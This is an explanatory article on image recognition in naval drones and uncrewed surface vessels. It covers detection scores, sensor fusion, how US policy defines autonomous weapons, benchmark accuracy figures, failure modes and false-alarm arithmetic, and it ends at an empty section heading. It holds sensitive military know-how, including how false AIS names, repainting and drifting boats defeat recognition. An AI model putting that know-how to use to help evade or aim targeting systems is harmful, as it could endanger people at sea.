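# Image recognition on naval drones and autonomous ships: how reliable it is and who answers for its errors

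## What do image-recognition drones and autonomous ships do in naval targeting?

Navies use drones and autonomous ships with cameras and trained software to find vessels, identify their type and follow them, so that a commander can decide whether to attack. The military term for this software is automatic target recognition (ATR). An uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV), or drone, is an aircraft with no one aboard. An uncrewed surface vessel (USV), or sea drone, is a boat or ship with no one aboard, steered by a remote operator, software or both. Both carry electro-optical and infrared (EO/IR) sensors, which are cameras that detect visible light and heat. Some of these craft only watch and report, some carry missiles, and one-way attack craft carry an explosive charge that destroys them when they strike.

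The US Navy set up Task Force 59 in 2021 to bring uncrewed craft and artificial intelligence into its Middle East operations. In a 2022 exercise, uncrewed vessels picked out training targets and sent the information to command centres ashore, according to Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026). The Navy's Fighting Instructions of February 2026 give medium-sized uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) a wider role of "scouting, screening, and striking". Ukraine had by then made sea drones a major weapon in the Black Sea, and US forces first used them in combat in July 2026. Before that month, American USVs had mostly done surveillance, patrol and rescue, according to Anadolu Agency's *US sea drones enter combat*.

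Detection means noticing an object on the water, classification means naming its type, such as tanker, tug or patrol boat, and identification means establishing which particular vessel it is, or whose. Software that labels a boat "patrol boat" has classified it. Neighbouring states may all own patrol boats, so the label doesn't establish whose boat it is, which is the most important question before an attack. Officers and vendors often write "identify" for any of the three.

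### From a camera frame to a score

In a hypothetical case, a USV patrolling a strait encounters a 12-metre boat four kilometres away. Its thermal camera produces an image of perhaps 640 by 512 pixels, and the software has to work out the boat's type from the pixels the boat covers. Seen side-on through a lens with a 20-degree field of view, the boat is five or six pixels wide. A 2-degree zoom lens increases that to about 55 pixels, but the camera then covers only a tenth as much of the horizon.

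The software that examines the frame is a detector, nearly always a neural network. Ljulj, Štambuk and Slapničar, in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Naval Capability Development*, describe modern machine learning as a statistical process that derives a rule from data. For a ship detector, the data are pictures in which people have drawn a rectangle around every vessel and labelled its type. The network consists of layers of simple units, each of which combines several input numbers into one output number, and the connections between units have adjustable strengths. During training, the network predicts the rectangles and types for each picture. A formula measures how far these predictions are from the human labels, and an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the gap. After many repetitions, the engineers freeze the strengths and install the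 network on the boat.

The network learns to identify ships from the patterns of pixels that went along with each label in its training pictures. Nobody writes a rule such as "a patrol boat has a gun on the foredeck". If nearly all the patrol boats in those pictures were grey, grey paint may strongly affect how the network labels a ship, and the engineers may not know it.

For the boat in the strait, the detector returns a rectangle, a class and a confidence score, such as "patrol boat, 0.84". A common method computes the score from a raw number for each class the network can assign. Suppose these numbers are 4 for patrol boat, 2 for fishing boat and 1 for tug. The software raises the constant *e* (about 2.72) to each of these powers, which gives 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, then divides each result by the total to get scores of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Apart from rounding, the scores must add up to one,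 even if the vessel is a pilot launch, a type missing from the list. All three classes are then wrong, but one may still score high. Other detectors score each class separately, so the scores need not add up to one, but an unfamiliar boat may still score high.

A detection score of 0.84 measures how strongly the pixels match a learned pattern. It can be read as an 84 percent chance of being right only if someone has checked many detections with scores near 0.84 against the truth and found about 84 percent of them correct. Engineers call such scores calibrated. The result applies to the waters, weather and vessels in the test, and may not hold for others. An engineer also sets a threshold, perhaps 0.5, and the software discards every detection that scores less. A lower threshold keeps more detections of distant boats, but also more of wave crests and buoys.

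A single frame shows only one moment, so a tracker compares the boxes in successive frames, estimates where each vessel should appear next, and links the boxes that fit. The linked boxes form a track, which ties successive observations to one object over time. The label "patrol boat" now belongs to the track and stays there even if the tracker mistakenly links a box from another vessel.

### What radar, AIS and cameras contribute

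The boat's computer next compares the track with what its other sensors supply.

Radar measures a vessel's distance and bearing from the echoes of radio waves, and a computer works out its course and speed from repeated measurements. It works in the dark, and the longer-wave S-band type copes well with rain and fog. But ordinary navigation radar does not identify the type of vessel. *Maritime Counter-USV Systems*, by SEA.AI, a company that sells camera-based detection software as an alternative, makes this point and also warns that small, low boats can escape radar altogether. Radar's angular resolution is also coarse. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 0.5 to 1 degree for X-band radar, the sharper of the two common types. One degree at ten kilometres spans about 175 metres, so two small boats side by side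 may show up as one echo.

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio broadcast in which a ship reports its own name, registration number, dimensions, position, course and speed. It is the only one of the three sources that routinely provides a name. But all the data comes from the ship itself, and a crew can switch the transmitter off or send false data. Liu and colleagues list both among the system's weaknesses, along with radio interference. A missing signal is also weak evidence, since many small craft carry no AIS.

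A camera supplies what the other two lack, the look of the vessel. It does so only when enough light gets through. The standard formula for a hazy picture, which Liu and colleagues use to generate training images, is

*g* = *f* · *t* + *A* · (1 − *t*)

where *f* is the clear picture, *t* is the share of its light that survives the trip to the lens, *A* is the glow of the air, and *g* is what the camera records. At *t* = 0.2, every difference between light and dark on the boat shrinks to a fifth of its true size beneath a uniform veil. Thermal cameras work at night and in much bad weather, though heavy rain and hot backgrounds disturb them. There is a further weakness that no lens cures. The owner of a vessel controls its appearance, and can repaint it, change its flag or load it with nets, as crews of disguised boats do.

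To combine the sources, the computer has to establish that a rectangle in a picture, an echo on the radar and a name in a radio message all belong to the same ship. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NavEYE*, set out one way of doing this for civil navigation. Their system first pairs radar contacts with AIS reports. For each possible pair it takes the differences in latitude, longitude, speed and course, and divides each by the normal measurement error for that quantity. It then squares the four results, adds them and takes the square root:

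*D* = √[(Δlat/σ<sub>lat</sub>)² + (Δlon/σ<sub>lon</sub>)² + (Δspeed/σ<sub>speed</sub>)² + (Δcourse/σ<sub>course</sub>)²]

If a radar contact and an AIS report differ by twice the normal error in latitude and by the normal error in both longitude and speed, but their courses match, the pair gets *D* = √6, or about 2.4. The system rejects pairs with *D* above a fixed limit, then picks the one-to-one matching with the smallest total *D* from the rest. It merges the two positions in each matched pair, giving radar less weight as distance grows, because radar's position error increases with range while the error in AIS's satellite-based position stays roughly constant. It then matches the merged contacts with the camera's rectangles by bearing and distance.

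This last step is the easiest to get wrong because a single camera measures bearing well but distance badly. When several ships lie in nearly the same direction, the system can assign the wrong name to a ship in the image. NavEYE uses distance as well as bearing to reduce that ambiguity.

None of the four terms in the formula for *D* concerns the ship's name, an omission that matters more in war than in civil navigation. If a vessel broadcasts its true position under a false name, the broadcast will match its radar echo, and the system will attach the false name to the ship. A conflict between the AIS entry ("fishing vessel") and the camera's class ("patrol boat") could reveal the false name, but only if the system is built to compare them and the camera's class is right.

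### Report, decision and attack

The operator ashore now receives a symbol on a chart for the grey boat, with a class, a score, and perhaps a name or a cropped picture. Radio capacity limits what the USV can send. AFCEA's *The U.S. Navy Breaks New Ground With Unmanned Autonomy*, written by a retired captain who works for a Navy research centre, recommends that software transmit only what is vital for the decision-maker. That is sensible engineering, but the operator then sees only what the software selects, and a boat that scored below the threshold may never appear on the screen.

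Navies usually say that a person then decides whether to attack. In 2023, during the exercise Digital Talon, the US Navy fired live munitions from an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) in the Middle East for the first time. A T38 Devil Ray boat hit a target boat with small missiles. According to the Navy's account in EIN Presswire's *Exercise Digital Talon Advances Unmanned Lethality at Sea*, a human operator at a centre ashore made the engagement decisions.

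In a 2025 demonstration for the US Joint Staff, software handled more of the targeting chain. Three USVs, each with EO/IR cameras and radar, patrolled for boats acting as threats. According to AFCEA, the recognition software on each USV detected, classified and tracked these boats. When one USV confirmed a contact of interest, it alerted the others by radio, and all three accelerated into an intercept formation. AFCEA presents this as a validation of automatic target recognition at sea. Its article documents that the parts worked together on that occasion, but it gives no count of correct and mistaken labels, and the threats were simulated.

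### Four degrees of delegation

How much a recognition error matters depends on what the software is allowed to do with its output. This section describes four common arrangements.

In its most limited role, the software draws a box around a contact, labels its class and alerts a person, who does the rest. A mistake wastes that person's attention or, worse, misdirects it.

The software may also follow a target that a person chose. The operator marks one boat, and the tracker keeps the camera or the craft on it. Once the boat is marked, its class label hardly matters, but the tracker must not switch to a different boat.

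Software can also steer a weapon's final approach, usually because jamming may cut the radio link in the last stretch. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Switchblade 600, an attack drone whose earlier versions could pursue a selected target even after losing the data connection. The operator has already approved the attack by then and can no longer call it off.

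In the most autonomous systems, the software selects the target itself. People set an area, a time period and a target description, and the weapon attacks an object within those limits if the detector's score for a match passes a threshold. Ukrainian intelligence has said that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, can select targets this way.

U.S. policy mainly distinguishes weapon systems by whether an operator selects their targets. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Within that limit, its software may find, track, identify and rank potential targets, time the shot and home in on the target. The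 directive does not cover weapons that a person guides by hand all the way.

Whether a person or the software selects the target depends on what counts as a "specific target group". A particular flotilla of enemy vessels counts, but a general class of target, or even one particular model, does not. An order to sink any missile boat of a given type inside a given stretch of sea therefore leaves the selection to the software, even though a person wrote the order and launched the weapon. Just Security raises the harder question of whether a swarm of drones sent against a tank formation may hunt for the individual tanks if the formation has scattered by the time the drones arrive. A flotilla that dispersed would raise the same difficulty, which would be worse if the software had to distinguish the flotilla's boats from a surrounding fishing fleet.

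People also use two looser terms alongside these definitions. "Human in the loop" means a person must approve each attack, and "human on the loop" means a person watches and can stop it. Just Security roughly equates the first with semi-autonomous weapons and the second with "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, which select targets themselves while an operator can intervene. The same hardware can be used either way, so what a system does in service depends on its orders as well as its software. Anduril's Altius drone, for example, can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone under supervision, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to engage.

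Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials and analysts often say it does. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, since the first concerns written policy and the second current practice. The same news report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a targeting doctrine approved that April, which covers future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A presidential memorandum of June 2026 also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, so the definitions in it may change. The Navy plans "Delegated Autonomy Levels"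 to set what each unit, crewed or uncrewed, may do independently.

### Steering alone and choosing targets alone

A boat's ability to cross an ocean on its own does not show that it can choose what to attack. Navigation software needs to detect an object, work out where it is heading and avoid it. It can treat a tanker and a warship alike as obstacles, and a wrong label may do no harm as long as the boat keeps clear. Target selection requires telling the two apart. The US directive reflects this difference by excluding unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are.

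AFCEA complains that writers use "unmanned" and "autonomous" interchangeably, although most of the US Navy's uncrewed platforms are remotely piloted and need a controller the whole time. Anadolu Agency called the July 2026 strike by three Corsair USVs the debut of "autonomous maritime attack systems", but the target was a maintenance facility in a port, a fixed target that no software had to pick out from other traffic. The Corsair can run autonomously or under remote supervision (gCaptain, *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz*, 2026), but this refers to how the boat travels rather than to target recognition.

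The T38 Devil Ray, the boat from Digital Talon, illustrates both the difference and how vendors blur it. Its manufacturer, MARTAC, has chosen SEA.AI's recognition system for its USVs. MarineLink's *MARTAC Integrates SEA.AI Maritime Machine Vision on USVs* claims that the system works "without requiring human review of imagery" and reports each contact's type, heading and proximity instead of sending raw video. It cites an eight-day voyage in May 2026, in which a T38 reportedly sailed by itself more than 400 nautical miles from the Californian coast and dealt with several real vessels on the way. It argues that no remote operator can be relied on to watch the images at that distance.

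If the voyage went as described, it would show that the boat detected and avoided other ships, but not how many of them the software would have labelled correctly. The announcement lists surveillance, security and patrol as missions and doesn't claim that the system chooses targets. Another promotional text, Unmanned Systems Technology's *SEA.AI Visual Intelligence & Sensor Fusion for Safer Uncrewed Operations*, credits the company with a database of over 150 million images. A large database probably helps in training, but its size doesn't show how often the software makes mistakes, and the MARTAC announcement gives no error rate.

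## How often does image recognition identify a vessel correctly?

In public tests, the best software finds about nine in ten vessels when the pictures resemble those it was trained on. Identifying a particular vessel is harder, and few researchers have tested it. *Aerial Maritime Vessel Detection and Identification* (Barisic Kulas, Petric and Bogdan, 2025) describes software that recognised a known boat in 99.7 percent of its appearances on one day and 54 percent on another. These results come from research systems because navies and vendors seldom publish error rates for the software they use or sell.

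### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a test contains 100 hostile patrol boats and 400 harmless vessels. The software flags 90 vessels as hostile, of which 80 are patrol boats and 10 are harmless. Recall, the share of real targets that the software finds, is 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. Precision, the share of flagged vessels that really are targets, is 80 out of 90, or 89 percent. The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless vessels that the software flags as hostile, is 10 out of 400, or 2.5 percent. In symbols:

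recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

false-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Here the true positives (TP) are the 80 patrol boats found, the false negatives (FN) are the 20 missed, the false positives (FP) are the 10 harmless vessels flagged, and the true negatives (TN) are the 390 harmless vessels not flagged.

Calculating the false-alarm rate requires that count of 390, and detection tests usually have no comparable count. Software that searches a picture for boats could draw a box around any patch of water, and nobody can count the boxes it didn't draw. Most maritime benchmarks, the shared test sets on which researchers compare their software, therefore give recall and precision but no false-alarm rate.

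Raising the score threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off in one number. To calculate it, the tester lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve, which is 1 for perfect software. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average AP across all classes. Because mAP covers many possible thresholds and a navy has to choose one, a mAP of 0.9 does not mean that the software is right nine times in ten.

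The tester must also decide how well a box has to fit. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the software's box and the human-drawn box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. The mAP50 score requires an IoU of at least 0.5, while the stricter mAP50–95 averages the results for ten limits from 0.5 to 0.95. In both, the same position error lowers the IoU more for a small object than for a large one. A box three pixels too far to the left has an IoU of 0.89 if the boat is 50 pixels wide, but only 0.45 if the boat is 8 pixels wide. The distant boat then counts as missed, even though the box would have drawn an operator's attention to the right spot.

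### Finding one known boat from the air

Barisic Kulas and colleagues built their system for a 2023 robotics competition in Abu Dhabi, which their University of Zagreb team won. A small drone had to search about ten square kilometres of sea, without satellite navigation, for a target boat moving among similar boats. The team had two photographs of the target.

A detector drew a box around every boat in view. The software then deleted blue and white pixels, mainly to remove the sea, and compared what was left in each box with the two photographs. It counted matching corners and other small patterns, and measured how much the boat's mix of hues differed from that in the photographs. The software reported the target if the colours matched very closely, or if they matched less closely but the patterns also supported a match. A person then confirmed or rejected the report.

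Barisic Kulas and colleagues tested this method on 513 images showing the target and one decoy, and on 996 images from another day showing the target and two decoys. Precision was 99.6 percent and recall 54.0 percent on the 513 images, while both were 99.7 percent on the 996 images. When the software reported the target it was nearly always right, but it missed almost half of the target's appearances in the 513 images. The detector alone reached a mAP50 of 0.929 for boats in general on those same images, so most of the misses probably arose in the identification step.

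Distance explains some of the failures. In one, the boat was so far away that even an enlarged picture contained no usable patterns, and strong light had shifted its colours. But distance can't explain all of them, because boats were on average larger in the images from the bad day, covering 0.65 percent of the picture compared with 0.37 percent.

The researchers also trained a neural network to separate the target from other boats, using real and computer-generated pictures of the target. This network did worse, although they had expected it to do better because it was trained on more pictures of the target than a real mission would supply. On the 513 images, its recall was 11.7 percent and its precision was 86.2 percent. On the 996 images, its recall was 97.3 percent and its precision was 92.8 percent. The researchers suspect that the boats were too small in the pictures for the network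 to learn what set the target apart.

Two photographs were enough to recognise one boat from up to about 500 metres, at least in good conditions. The result is narrow because the experiment had only one target, at most two decoys and two days of filming. Successive video frames also look much alike, so the 996 images provide far less evidence than 996 independent trials would. The method suits some boats better than others. It has a step that deletes white pixels, which would erase most of a white boat, so the team switches that step off when the description of the target mentions white or blue. Comparing hues would probably help little with warships, which are usually grey, because grey has no clear hue.

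### Scores on maritime benchmarks

Larger tests mostly measure an easier task, detecting whether a vessel or other obstacle is present. The Maritime Computer Vision challenges are competitions in which organisers score teams' software on the same pictures. *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* (Kiefer, Žust and colleagues, 2025) and *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) report the results of two rounds. In *Multi-Modal Graph Neural Network-Inspired Vessel Identification and Tracking for UAV-Based Maritime Surveillance*, Zhao, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested their own detector on drone footage of the Yangtze at Wuhan. The table gives the scores of each competition's winner and of the detector Zhao and colleagues chose for their system.

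| Test | Pictures | Possible labels | What it measured | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiefer and colleagues, 2025: obstacles | USV view; 1,203 test images | Water, sky, obstacle | Detection | Recall 88.0%, precision 81.6% |
| Kiefer and colleagues, 2025: buoys | Ship's camera; 2,268 test images, some of distant, barely visible buoys | Buoy | Detection | mAP50 0.742, mAP50–95 0.320 |
| Kiefer and colleagues, 2026: thermal images | 381 test images; German, British and Dutch waters | Vessel, navigational object | Detection and a coarse type | mAP50 0.827, mAP50–95 0.487 |
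| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | UAV at 150 to 300 metres; 12,000 images for training and testing; sun, haze, glare and night | Three classes | Detection and a coarse type | Recall 93.6%, precision 97.2%, mAP50 0.978, mAP50–95 0.820 |

The Yangtze scores are by far the highest, but they do not show that Zhao and colleagues have the best software. All their pictures come from one stretch of river, so the test images showed water, banks and traffic similar to those in the training images. A fair comparison would run every system on the same images.

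The thermal score is also problematic because the winning team combined six models, which together needed about 100 seconds per image on a data-centre processor. A boat travelling at 40 knots covers two kilometres in that time. The organisers' simple detector processed about 32 images a second, but its mAP50 was only 0.631. The winners also trained on the 381 test images, without their labels. The competition rewarded this, but it means the software had already adapted to the images on which the organisers scored it.

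Some of the measured errors are mistakes in the human labels. The third-place team found inconsistent labels for wind turbines in the training data, and correcting them raised its mAP50–95 by 0.027, more than any other single technique in the thermal competition. A navy that labels its own images carelessly will train its software on the mistakes and test it against them.

Scores drop when software has to distinguish several kinds of object. In another 2026 challenge, teams had to outline everything in pictures taken from a USV's viewpoint and sort moving obstacles into eight classes, including swimmers, buoys and paddle boards. The organisers used panoptic quality, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many objects the software recognises with how exactly it outlines them. According to Kiefer and colleagues, the winner scored 95.8 on water, sky and fixed obstacles but 37.7 on moving ones,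 for which a specialised method outside the competition reached 43.0. Apart from row boats, all boats and ships formed a single class, so a system could have scored 100 without distinguishing a trawler from a frigate.

Other well-known datasets have the same limit. SeaDronesSee contains drone pictures for search and rescue. *SFFR* (2025) describes a version with 246 pairs of visible and infrared pictures for training and 61 for validation, in which "boat" is one category alongside swimmers, floaters and life jackets. *WUTDet* (2026) is far larger, with 381,378 ships in 100,576 pictures from a ship's camera, but it labels them all "ship". High scores on these datasets show that software can find vessels, but they are little evidence that it can recognise a vessel's type and no evidence that it can identify a particular vessel.

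### Tests of the particular vessel

Vessel re-identification is the study of how to tell whether two pictures show the same ship. In the usual test, the software receives a picture of one ship and ranks other pictures by how closely they resemble it. It does well if it ranks pictures of the same ship highest.

*Multi-Scale Correlation-Aware Transformer for Maritime Vessel Re-Identification* (2025) attributes the lack of research on re-identifying vessels mainly to a shortage of public pictures labelled by individual vessel. It lists datasets of 107 vessels (5,523 images), 163 warships (4,780 images) and 1,248 vessels (30,587 images). Thermal datasets can be smaller. *Vessel Re-identification and Activity Detection in Thermal Domain for Maritime Surveillance* (2024) uses pictures of 40 small and 32 large vessels.

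A ship is easier to identify in a small collection because fewer other ships look like it. The usual test always includes the right ship in the collection, but a patrol at sea may meet a vessel that isn't on file, and its software must be able to detect that there is no match. Sister ships, which are built to one design, would make this harder.

Zhao and colleagues also identify vessels, but by their movement rather than their appearance. Their software estimates each vessel's position from the drone's images and flight data, then looks for an AIS track that moves the same way. In eight video sequences, 98.4 percent of the matches it made were right, and it made 96.9 percent of the matches it should have. In one flight, two vessels had no AIS data, and the software correctly left them unnamed. Correcting the coordinates for the drone's own movement raised the precision of simple distance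 comparisons from about 15 percent to over 92 percent.

These are good results for river traffic whose crews broadcast their vessels' real names. They measure whether the software matched each broadcast to the right vessel, and the camera supplies only the vessel's position.

### What makes recognition fail

**Distant objects cover few pixels.** In the 2026 thermal data, 63.4 percent of the labelled objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, and the median navigational object measured about 8 by 19. A detection network shrinks the picture in stages as it extracts patterns, often to one thirty-second of its original width. At that scale, an object 8 pixels wide fills a quarter of the width of one cell, and the surrounding water fills the rest. Liu and colleagues explain that the later layers can lose small objects altogether, while the earlier layers keep the detail but also respond to ripples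 and reflections. Feeding the network a larger picture helps but requires more processing. The runner-up in the thermal challenge tried widths from 1,024 to 1,600 pixels, and the largest pictures contain about 2.4 times as many pixels as the smallest.

**Glare.** Sunlight reflected off the sea can saturate part of a camera's sensor, erasing all detail in that part of the picture. Light scattered by many small waves produces bright specks that resemble distant boats. Kiefer and colleagues found that the runner-up in the 2025 obstacle challenge performed better than the winner in sun glitter, heavy reflections, rain and fog. It also raised the fewest false alarms over small objects, but it found fewer obstacles overall.

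A USV's camera sits close to the water, so spray can leave drops or dried salt on the lens that blur or hide part of the picture. The software may miss a boat in that part while still labeling everything else normally, leaving the operator with a plausible report that omits the boat.

**Waves.** A camera two metres above a calm sea has a horizon about five kilometres away, and it sees a small boat at that distance almost edge-on. Ordinary waves can hide the boat's hull for seconds at a time, and the camera's pitching blurs the part still visible. Breaking crests also cause false detections because they appear as short bright shapes on dark water. A camera on a UAV looks down over the crests, so waves hide fewer hulls, but most vessels then appear against moving water instead of sky.

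**Infrared clutter.** A thermal camera detects a boat by its contrast with its surroundings, which engineers express as the signal-to-clutter ratio:

SCR = |*μ*<sub>t</sub> − *μ*<sub>b</sub>| / *σ*<sub>b</sub>

where *μ*<sub>t</sub> is the average brightness of the target, *μ*<sub>b</sub> that of the background around it, and *σ*<sub>b</sub> the amount by which the background varies. Suppose a boat is 12 units brighter than the sea. If the sea varies by 3 units, the ratio is 4 and the boat stands out. If sun-warmed ripples raise the variation to 10 units, the ratio drops to 1.2, although the boat is as warm as before.

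In *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection*, Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues (2026) review more than 1,000 papers on finding targets a few pixels across at sea, on land and in the air. They conclude that no current method handles all the main difficulties at once. They also find no large, realistic dataset that covers those difficulties evenly, so developers can report steady gains on test images that omit the hardest scenes.

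A network can learn to neglect rare vessels because training reduces its total error, and common vessels contribute most of that total. If one boat in a hundred in the training pictures is a missile boat, a network that never uses the label "missile boat" can still be right 99 percent of the time. Pictures taken in bad weather are also scarce in training data. Song, Huo and colleagues (2025) addressed both shortages in *Domain Adaptation from Generated Multi-Weather Images for Unsupervised Maritime Object Classification*, using artificial pictures with balanced ship types and varied weather. Classification of real pictures improved, most of all for rare types and rare weather. The approach is limited for military use because a generator that has seen few pictures of a certain warship may draw it wrongly.

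Detectors can identify a type of vessel fairly well even when the dataset contains few images of it. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) tested detectors with shore cameras. The detectors located undisguised USVs 91 to 96 percent of the time and classified them correctly 84 to 96 percent of the time, although the dataset held only 261 USV images.

**Distribution shift** is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use, such as new waters, a new camera or a new viewing angle. Barisic Kulas and colleagues compared a detector trained only on pictures taken from other boats with one also trained on pictures from the air. On their 513 drone images from Abu Dhabi, mAP50–95 was 0.517 for the boat-trained detector and 0.773 for the other. On the 996 images, the scores were 0.558 and 0.817. The team had expected little difference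 because the drone's camera pointed forward, which gives a view fairly close to that from a boat.

The viewing angle probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The better detector was trained on 24,858 images and the other on 6,511, and the larger set included pictures of the competition's target boat. Still, their mAP50 scores differed much less (0.867 against 0.929 on the 513 images), which suggests that the boat-trained detector found most boats but placed its bounding boxes poorly.

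An average score can hide poor performance in particular conditions. *Why Domain Matters* (Wille, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the detection of underwater objects varied considerably with the scene, the look of the water and the position of the camera, and that the usual overall scores hid the failures. The same can happen with ships on the surface. Suppose a detector has 95 percent recall in open water and 60 percent in a crowded harbour. If nine-tenths of the test vessels were in open water and the rest in the harbour, its average recall is 91.5 percent, but a commander about to use it in a crowded harbour needs to know the 60 percent figure.

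### Detectors that rely on the wake

A moving boat leaves a wake that may be longer and easier to detect than its hull. Most training pictures show the two together, so a network can learn to treat the wake as evidence of a boat. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much this happens in *Hull First, Wake Second*.

The researchers took more than 3,000 images from each of three public collections: aerial pictures of ships, the Singapore Maritime Dataset, and SeaDronesSee. They labelled each vessel in the resulting set of about 10,000 images as having a clear wake, a weak wake or none, or an ambiguous one. They also traced the hulls, the wakes and the patches of water that only looked like wakes. Then they trained eight existing models, repeating the training three times with different random starting points. Besides overall AP, they measured four signs that a model relied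 on wakes: its AP on vessels with little or no wake, its AP on the group of vessels it handled worst, the number of false detections on wake-like water, and the average fall in a vessel's confidence score when they weakened the wake's contribution to the network's internal representation of the image.

All eight models depended on wakes to some degree. Their AP ranged from 51.9 to 58.9 out of 100 overall, but from 40.6 to 48.6 on vessels with little or no wake, and every model lost at least ten points. They produced between 90 and 131 false detections on wake-like water. Weakening the wake lowered the average confidence score by 0.18 to 0.24, so a boat that scored 0.65 with its wake could drop below a threshold of 0.5 without it.

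The researchers' own detector, HullWake, takes the position of the box from the hull alone. It also samples a strip of water at each end of the hull, because software can confuse bow and stern, but this evidence can only adjust the confidence score. During training, a penalty applies whenever a prediction changes sharply after the wake is weaker, or whenever the wake by itself produces a high score. Wang and colleagues report these results:

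| Model | Overall AP | AP with little or no wake | False detections on wake-like water | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, the detector on which HullWake builds | 54.6 | 43.2 | 118 | 0.226 |
| Mask2Former, the best of the eight existing models | 58.9 | 48.6 | 90 | 0.178 |
| HullWake | 61.8 | 54.6 | 62 | 0.128 |

Faster R-CNN performed worse when given the extra wake information without those penalties, because it relied more on wakes to detect vessels. Its AP on vessels with little or no wake fell to 41.9, and its false detections on wake-like water rose to 137.

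The ten-point gap probably overstates the wake's effect. Slow and anchored boats may also be smaller than fast ones or closer to a cluttered shore, and either would make them harder to detect. The fall in confidence is better evidence because it comes from comparing the same vessel with and without the wake's full contribution. HullWake also had an advantage over the ordinary detectors because it learned from the traced wakes as well as from boxes. It reduced the problem but still lost seven points on vessels with little or no wake.

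The worrying case for a navy is an armed boat that drifts with its engine off until a target comes near. A detector tested mostly on moving boats could score very well on average and still be poor at detecting such a boat. The study measured only whether the software found a vessel, so it does not show how much wakes also affect whether the software labels it a "patrol boat" or a "fishing boat".

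### Rare targets and false alarms

Even accurate software can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm, if hostile vessels are rare. Take a hypothetical strait with 200 boats, one of them hostile, and software with a recall of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. On average it flags 0.95 hostile boats and 199 × 0.05 = 9.95 harmless ones. The share of flags that are right is

0.95 / (0.95 + 9.95) = 0.087

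or under 9 percent. The operator receives about eleven alarms, roughly ten of them false.

The software performs as well in this strait as it did in the laboratory, but its precision also depends on the mix of vessels. In a test with 100 hostile and 100 harmless boats, it would flag 95 hostile boats and 5 harmless ones, a precision of 95 percent. That figure does not apply to a sea full of fishing boats. For half the alarms in the strait to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent.

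The Abu Dhabi results allow a rough estimate of how precision would fall with more boats. If all three boats appeared equally often in the 996 images, decoys appeared twice as often as the target. On that assumption, the method based on two photographs mistook a decoy for the target in about 0.16 percent of the decoys' appearances, and the specially trained network did so in about 3.8 percent. If 199 other boats were each mistaken for the target at the same rates, precision would fall from 99.7 to about 76 percent for the photograph method and from 92.8 to about 12 percent for the network. The two methods looked fairly similar in the competition, but among 200 boats the network would mostly produce false alarms, while the photograph method would still be useful for searching.

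A second look often repeats the first error, because a fishing boat whose outline resembles a patrol boat's in one frame will usually resemble it in the next. Two successive false alarms on the same harmless boat are therefore more likely than the 0.25 percent (0.05 × 0.05) expected if errors were independent. A second look helps more when it comes from another angle or another sensor.

How serious these false alarms are depends on what happens after the software flags a boat. A watch officer can check the eleven flagged boats in an hour or two, and may be glad not to have to examine the other 189. A weapon that attacks every flagged boat without such a check would attack ten harmless ones.

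### Public scores and classified systems

These figures are for public systems, and a navy's own software may perform better or worse. A navy may have thousands of labelled pictures of foreign warships, along with longer lenses and more sensitive thermal cameras than university researchers can afford, so its software may identify those ships much better than the public systems do. It may also do worse in service than in public tests, because it has to run on a small onboard computer and because opponents have good reason to avoid looking like the training pictures. Public scores are not enough to determine which effect is larger.

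Even researchers working on military problems have struggled to get suitable data. The European Defence Agency commissioned *Artificial Intelligence for Automatic Detection Recognition, Identification (DRI) and Tracking* (2022) from everis Aerospace and Defence to examine ship detection from small drones. The team couldn't find the military and drone pictures it needed, so it used satellite images, which it judged comparable. In doing so, it disregarded much of the distribution shift between satellite images and those from a low-flying drone.

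The study also shows that a detector's score depends strongly on the test set, so readers cannot infer the score on one set from the score on another. everis Aerospace and Defence trained and tested one detector design on several collections of radar images, which are formed from echoes rather than light. The design reached a precision of 95.4 percent and a recall of 89.2 percent on one collection, but only 65.1 and 57.6 percent on another.

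Public benchmarks also have no "hostile" class, because whether a vessel is hostile depends on who controls it and what its crew intends. A classified system may combine camera output with intelligence on both, but no image benchmark tests that combination.

Some findings also apply to secret systems. Distant boats cover few pixels in any navy's images, and when targets are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. If a navy announced that its software was "95 percent accurate", the figure would mean little without the number of hostile and harmless vessels in the test, their distances, the sea and weather conditions, and whether the software had to find a vessel, identify its type or recognise a particular ship.

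## What happens when the system loses its target and follows another vessel?

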